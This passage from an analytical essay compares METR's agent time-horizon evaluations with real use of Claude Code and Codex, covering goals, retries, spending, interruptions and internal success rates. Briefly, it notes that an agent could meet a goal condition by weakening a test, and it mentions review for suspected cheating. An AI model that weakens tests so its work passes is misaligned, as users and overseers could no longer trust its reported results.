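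A goal in Claude Code goes further by preventing the agent from stopping too early. Each time Claude finishes a turn, a smaller model checks the conversation so far against the user's condition and classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible to meet. If the condition is not yet met, Claude starts another turn, guided by the smaller model's explanation.

The feature resembles the repeated submissions that McFadyen and colleagues allowed, except that the smaller model replaces the hidden grader. The smaller model can't run commands or open files, so it can check only what appears in the conversation. If Claude reports that the pipeline's totals are correct without printing them, the smaller model can't recompute them. Anthropic therefore advises users to name a specific check, such as a test command that must succeed, and to list anything that must not change, such as other test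 files. Without that list, an agent could satisfy the condition by weakening a test.

Codex has a similar feature, but the agent doing the work also judges whether the goal is complete. According to OpenAI's guide to goals, Codex must compare the objective with test results, files or other evidence before marking the goal complete. A separate model might notice something the working agent missed, while the working agent can open files and run more tests, but neither has access to a hidden grader's checks.

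Users who want a stricter rule in Claude Code can write a "Stop hook", a script that runs whenever Claude tries to finish and decides whether it can stop. A script that runs a fixed set of tests comes close to oracle feedback if the agent can't edit the tests and they cover everything the user wants. It's easy to keep the agent from editing the tests, but they rarely cover everything, because users can't write tests for requirements they haven't thought of.

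The difference matters more the longer a loop runs. If the loop used the earlier tests, which accept 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, it would end with a correct solution to the pipeline task at most 69% of the time, however many attempts it made. With oracle feedback, its success rate would approach 100% as the number of attempts grew. Both figures assume independent attempts, but an agent in a real loop builds on its earlier work and may repeat the same misunderstanding.

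Both products have rules meant to stop unproductive loops. Claude Code returns control to the user if Claude answers for several turns in a row without using a tool. Codex doesn't continue automatically after a turn without tool use. Unlike the guard that McFadyen and colleagues used, neither rule checks for repeated answers, so an agent could keep running the same failing test without triggering either one.

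Claude Code keeps a goal active after a temporary technical failure, such as an overloaded server, but clears it if the user has run out of credit or if compaction can't shrink the context enough to fit. The user therefore usually keeps the work already done, whereas METR may have to repeat the whole run.

Claude Code can also repeat a prompt at fixed intervals until the user stops it or Claude decides the work is finished. This suits tasks that depend on outside events, such as checking every ten minutes whether a long computation has ended. Repeating a prompt this way is more like running an evaluation with no wall-clock limit than one with extra attempts.

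### Restarts and parallel attempts

A restart in an evaluation gives the agent a fresh environment. In a product, opening a new conversation clears the agent's context but keeps its changes to the user's files. If the first conversation left a mistake in the code, the second starts with that mistake but without the discussion that might explain it. The leftover work can also help, for instance if the first agent wrote good tests.

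To get a true restart, the user has to restore the files as well. Programmers often do this with version-control software such as Git, which saves the state of a project at chosen points. Going back to the last good version resembles returning to a checkpoint in Ord's constant-rate model, but the user has to recognise which version is good. Restoring the files also can't undo changes the agent made elsewhere, such as deleting records from a live database.

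Codex offers the clearest counterpart to best-of-k. *Codex Cloud Task Application* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a command that runs one to four cloud attempts at the same task so that the user can keep the best result. Each attempt runs in its own environment and can't overwrite the others.

In June 2026, OpenAI listed cloud tasks on the Plus plan only for GPT-5.3-Codex, not for the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Plus subscribers who wanted several cloud attempts therefore had to use an older model. They may have done better with a single run of a newer model, which can beat the best of several runs of its predecessor.

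Claude Code can run several sessions in the background, and Codex can run several threads, but people can use these for different tasks rather than for repeated attempts at the same one. OpenAI advises against letting two threads modify the same files. The "Ultra" reasoning setting in Codex may also start additional agents within a single request. The user then pays for all the agents' tokens but doesn't necessarily get several complete solutions to choose from.

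On the pipeline task, four independent attempts would include at least one correct solution 80% of the time. A user who relied on the same imperfect tests would end up with a correct solution 62% of the time. Clustering would probably make the real gain smaller.

Four cached runs of eight million tokens would cost $6.58 with GPT-6.2 Sol. Reviewing all four would cost $28, more than four times as much, if a reviewer's time costs $120 an hour and each review takes 3.5 minutes, the time METR's maintainers took to score a repair.

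## What users spend, retry and accept in practice

Most requests to coding agents are much smaller than the tasks near a model's time horizon, and users often step in before the agent finishes. OpenAI's researchers use thousands of dollars' worth of agent work a day, but their agents complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Critics cite such figures as evidence that METR's horizons overstate what agents can do. Since OpenAI's researchers have plenty of tokens, smaller budgets probably don't explain the gap between these figures and METR's horizons. Differences in the tasks, human completion times and required reliability could explain most of it.

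### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on November 18, estimates that in October 2026 coding agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks OpenAI's research staff gave them, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, these figures count only work completed without human intervention.

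OpenAI had explained its approach on September 6, in an earlier report with the same main title. An AI agent classified whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimates of how long each would take a person. METR instead times people on most of its tasks. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

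The September figures left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have no clear outcome and agents succeed at 46% of the other 70. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Leaving out unclear cases probably also makes the remaining tasks more like METR's, because success is harder to judge in open-ended work.

Counting successes that involved human help makes a large difference to the measured time horizon. Over the six months before the September report, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the November figures measure success in the same way but exclude these cases, the 13% success rate for March would have been at least 26% with them included. With a slope of 0.6, a rise from 13% to 26% corresponds to a horizon about 2.7 times as long. This may overstate the effect of the help itself,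 because some of the agents would have succeeded without it.

An agent that tests its code, finds a mistake and fixes it has still succeeded on its own, but if the researcher points out the mistake or asks for another try, that is an intervention. The November rate is therefore closer to pass@1 than to pass@k. But a researcher may abandon a failed session and start a new one. If the second session succeeds, the success rate is 50% if OpenAI counts each session and 100% if it counts the piece of work once. The September report gives no rule for this.

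The rates also vary greatly between kinds of work. TechRadar and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, give more of OpenAI's breakdown:

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
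| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

Some of these categories are broader than others, and they may overlap. Even so, a change in what researchers delegate could change the overall success rate substantially. Suppose researchers give agents only two kinds of work, monitoring and inference code. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%, even though the agents are no better at either kind of work.

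Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from such changes. The changes could also hide progress, since researchers who trust a better model may give it harder work. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

### What the researchers spend

OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at list prices, which are what an outside customer would pay for the same tokens:

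| Period in 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

In the September report's chart, reproduced by Willison (2026), the median was close to zero in February and about $150 in June. Willison guessed that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

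An engineer who earns $120 an hour is paid $960 for eight hours. At list prices, the median researcher's agents therefore cost two and a half times as much as such an engineer, and the agents of each user in the heaviest tenth cost at least as much as 24 engineers. OpenAI's own cost of producing the tokens may be much lower.

Median spending rose about 16-fold between June and October. Much of the increase came from running more agents for longer. Between May and October, agents' running time rose 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and over 10% ran at least 16. The spending records don't show whether the typical task got a larger budget, because the number of tasks also grew and the totals include agents that other agents started.

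Even so, these researchers can easily afford an evaluator's budget. At the prices used in the previous section, a 32-million-token run of the pipeline agent with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $20 with perfect caching and $258 without caching. The median researcher's daily spending would cover between 9 and 122 runs, depending on caching.

OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. In another internal poll, according to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model over a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. These trades were hypothetical, so the answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of value. Still, they suggest that an agent can be very useful to an expert even when it fails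 more than half of the longer tasks it tries alone.

Ordinary customers pay far less than the median researcher, whose October spending of $2,400 a day adds up to $48,000 over 20 working days. That is almost a hundred times the price of the most expensive ChatGPT Pro plan. A subscription can include more use than its price would buy at list prices, but hardly a hundred times more. At 8 to 60 cents for a typical Codex task, $2,400 would pay for at least 4,000 tasks.

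There is little public data on what individual subscribers and ordinary companies spend per task, so it isn't clear how often a limited allowance makes them stop an agent that would have succeeded. If they spend less, it may also be because their tasks are smaller, which wouldn't shorten a time horizon the way stopping early would.

### Short turns and frequent interruptions

Anthropic has better data on how long users let agents work. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's API. The paper measures each Claude Code turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

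The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months, but the longest turns grew much longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the duration that about one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

Anthropic compares these times with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable because turn length measures Claude's own running time. If Claude works five times as fast as a person, for example, a 42-minute turn covers three and a half hours of human work, and the median turn covers less than four minutes. A task can also take many turns, so a user could finish a five-hour project without any long turns.

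Anthropic concludes that current models could work with more autonomy than users give them, partly because the longest turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model. This suggests that users' habits and product improvements also mattered. I find this plausible for the longest turns. The 45-second median is weaker evidence, because someone who wants a one-line change doesn't need a five-hour run.

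Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. If interruptions were independent, a ten-turn session would contain at least one 61% of the time for an experienced user and 40% of the time for a newer one. Experienced users seem to let Claude act without asking first and interrupt when it goes wrong.

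Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, users interrupted because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. These users in effect set a wall-clock limit after the run had started. Given the interruption rates, users stop only about 1 to 1.5% of turns for these reasons.

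Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. In 35% of these stops, it offered a choice between approaches. In 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request, and in 12% it asked for a missing password, token or access permission. METR's self-contained tasks are meant to remove most of these reasons to stop. A user who answers Claude's question gives it information that a METR agent either has from the start or never gets.

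On the hardest tasks that Anthropic's staff gave Claude Code, the success rate doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic later claimed that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Infobae explains that Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person oversees it, and that no task Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

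### Restarts, abandoned work and accepted work

Users sometimes interrupt an agent that hasn't failed. In 7% of the interruptions Anthropic studied, the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to do the next step, such as testing the code, themselves. An evaluator would score both kinds of run as failures.

Company records can connect an agent's work to a change that the company later accepted. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from the software analytics company Jellyfish, combined Claude Code usage data with GitHub activity. Jellyfish grouped turns into sessions because it considered sessions a better match for measures of productivity. But it concentrated on the longest turns, so its sample is a poor guide to how often ordinary sessions fail.

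To study retries, researchers also need to know which sessions belong to the same task. Suppose users give an agent 100 tasks near its horizon, each in its own session, and it completes 50. They restart half of the failures and give up on the rest. With METR's thirds from the earlier example, a second attempt succeeds 17% of the time, which adds about four tasks. Users have accepted work on 54% of tasks, but only 43% of the 125 sessions succeeded. A record of accepted changes alone would contain 54 successes and no failures.

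The number of restarts is also a poor measure of how useful they are. In this example, users run 25 extra sessions to complete four more tasks. They would do better if they restarted only when the agent had made an unlucky mistake and gave up when the task was beyond it, but they may not be able to tell which has happened. Public data on how often users restart, and how often restarting works, are even scarcer than data on spending.

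Accepted work can still be wrong. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" from agents and said the output needs close review before anyone uses it at a larger scale. TechRadar reports that assignments that seem finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to fix. If OpenAI's classifier labels a session before anyone finds such a mistake, it will count a failure as a success.

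### Naam's argument against the horizons

In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that data from inside AI companies contradict the best-known forecasts. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

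Naam compares these times with horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The predicted horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one, which implies nearly nine hours, and 41 times as long as Google's, which implies a little over six hours. Both predictions extrapolate beyond the METR chart that Naam reproduces, where the longest 80% horizon is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

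Naam estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, is off by a factor of more than 100. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have under either that scenario or METR's trend, so the gap is widening.

Google's own conclusions seem to support him on the practical question. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and found that people remained involved even where agents had automated some of the work. However, agents could get much better at individual tasks without speeding up the whole process, if that process is waiting for computing power or for somebody's decision.

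Others had already questioned whether METR's tasks resemble real work. Epoch AI pointed out that they leave out much of what makes research difficult, such as coordinating five projects across a million lines of code without a clear test of success. In January 2026, Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. Witkin based part of this argument on differences from real work that METR's researchers had listed themselves. For example, programs score every task automatically, agents don't have to deal with other agents, and few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.

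That last difference concerns the tasks and is separate from the token budget. METR tasks rarely require an agent to work within a small compute limit. But a subscriber who has used most of a weekly limit wants the agent to use few tokens, even if the task doesn't require it.

### What could explain a 33-fold gap

OpenAI's two published success rates are enough for a rough fit of METR's curve. Take the geometric midpoints of the two groups, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as the lengths of their tasks:

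| Result of the fit | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October fit gives the same 80% horizon as Naam's, although his includes an adjustment and the October fit doesn't. Both 80% horizons in the table are far shorter than the tasks in the two groups used for the fit, so they are less certain than the 50% horizons. Including OpenAI's rates for shorter tasks could change the 80% horizons considerably.

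The fit supports Naam's claim of slow growth at 80%, where the horizon lengthened by only about 30% in seven months. But the 50% horizon became 2.6 times as long, doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's estimate of 131 days for models since 2023. The internal data therefore don't show a general slowdown. Agents improved more on the longer group of tasks than on the shorter one, which flattened the curve and limited the growth of the 80% horizon.

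Choosing 80% also makes the gap larger. In the October fit, the 50% horizon is about eight times the 80% horizon, whereas METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times its 80% horizons. If METR's ratio also holds for the predicted horizons, the gap is between 16-fold and 24-fold at 50%, compared with 33-fold at 80%.

Differences in the human times could explain much of the remaining gap. Kwa and colleagues timed newcomers to each task, and an OpenAI researcher who works on the same code every day would need less time. Naam accepts that this familiarity could change the times by as much as a factor of ten, and the factor was 5 to 18 for repairs to METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates describe people who know the code, dividing the gap by 5 to 18 reduces it to between nothing and a factor of about five.

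If they describe newcomers, this correction disappears. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time a human would take. Missing background can also directly worsen the agent's work, as when a researcher's request depends on a conversation the agent never saw. In that case the agent really is worse at the job, though the model might do well if it had the information a colleague has.

Errors in the estimated times would lower the measured 80% horizon further. If the classifier is typically wrong by a factor of four in either direction, it labels some long tasks as short and some short tasks as long, so agents fail more of the apparently short tasks and fewer of the apparently long ones. A true slope of 0.6 would then be measured as about 0.5, which would make the 80% horizon about 30% too short but leave the 50% horizon unchanged.

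The success standard has a similar effect. METR reports in its FAQ that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of using automatic scores. If a reviewer rejects one in ten solutions that pass the tests, whatever the task's length, then with a slope of 0.6 the 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of 1.3 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.2. If the reviewer rejects one in five, even an agent that passes every test can't exceed 80%, so it has no 80% horizon. Ambiguous requests and broken tools lower the success rate on short tasks in the same way, so Naam's adjustment for them is sensible.

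Finally, OpenAI's researchers delegate different work from the tasks METR tests. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and it has found that agents do worse on messier ones. Agents at OpenAI succeeded only a quarter of the time at writing inference code, which has to fit into large systems that other people keep changing.

Budgets and retries don't explain this gap well. OpenAI's researchers can spend more per run than METR, which should lengthen their agents' horizons if it has any effect. Their success rate excludes human help, so it is about as strict as METR's single runs. A more generous retry rule at OpenAI would raise the internal horizon, but only by a factor of 1.2 to 2.2 according to the earlier estimates.

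Naam is right that a nine-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean an agent given nine hours of a researcher's work will produce a good result four times out of five. But the internal data don't show that METR mismeasured its tasks. OpenAI could separate the possible causes of the gap by taking a sample of its researchers' tasks, timing outside contractors on them and running the agents under METR's rules. If the gap remained, the tasks themselves would be the most likely cause.

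### Evaluation rules and observed practice

The table gives the likely effect of replacing each of METR's usual rules with what users do. The multipliers are rough estimates worked out in this section and the section on retries.

| Rule | METR's evaluations | Observed practice | Likely effect on the horizon | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget, laboratory researchers | Enough that more would add little | Median of $2,400 a day at OpenAI; amount per task unknown | None, or longer | On benchmarks: almost no change in METR's one check, six to seven times longer on AISI's cyber tasks |
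| Token budget, ordinary subscribers | The same | Typically 8 to 60 cents per Codex task, by OpenAI's estimate | Shorter if the allowance ends long runs, otherwise none | Only by simulating smaller budgets on benchmarks |
| Time | A fixed limit per run | Median turn of 45 seconds; users can interrupt or resume later | Shorter if users lose patience, longer if they resume | Not for horizons; a longer limit helped on *CryptanalysisBench* |
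| Attempts in one session | One submission | Users can ask for corrections as often as they like | Longer, by about 1.5 to 1.8 times without feedback | On other benchmarks, not on METR's suite or in real use |
| Restarts and parallel attempts | About six runs, averaged | Most OpenAI researchers run four or more agents at once, perhaps on different tasks | Longer if the attempts share a task, by about 1.2 to 1.3 times when a model picks the best of six | Estimated from benchmark runs; frequency in real use unknown |
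| Who checks | A hidden program, with human review of suspected cheating | The user, visible tests or another model | Shorter if the user is stricter than the program, longer if mistakes go unnoticed | METR found that success drops when people judge the whole result |
| Human help | None during the run | Help in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI | Longer, by perhaps 2.7 times or more if helped successes count | OpenAI counted interventions, but without a comparison group |
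| Background knowledge | Self-contained tasks, timed on newcomers | Tasks that depend on earlier work, often done by people who know the code | Shorter, by up to 5 to 18 times if experts set the human time | On a handful of repairs to METR's own code |
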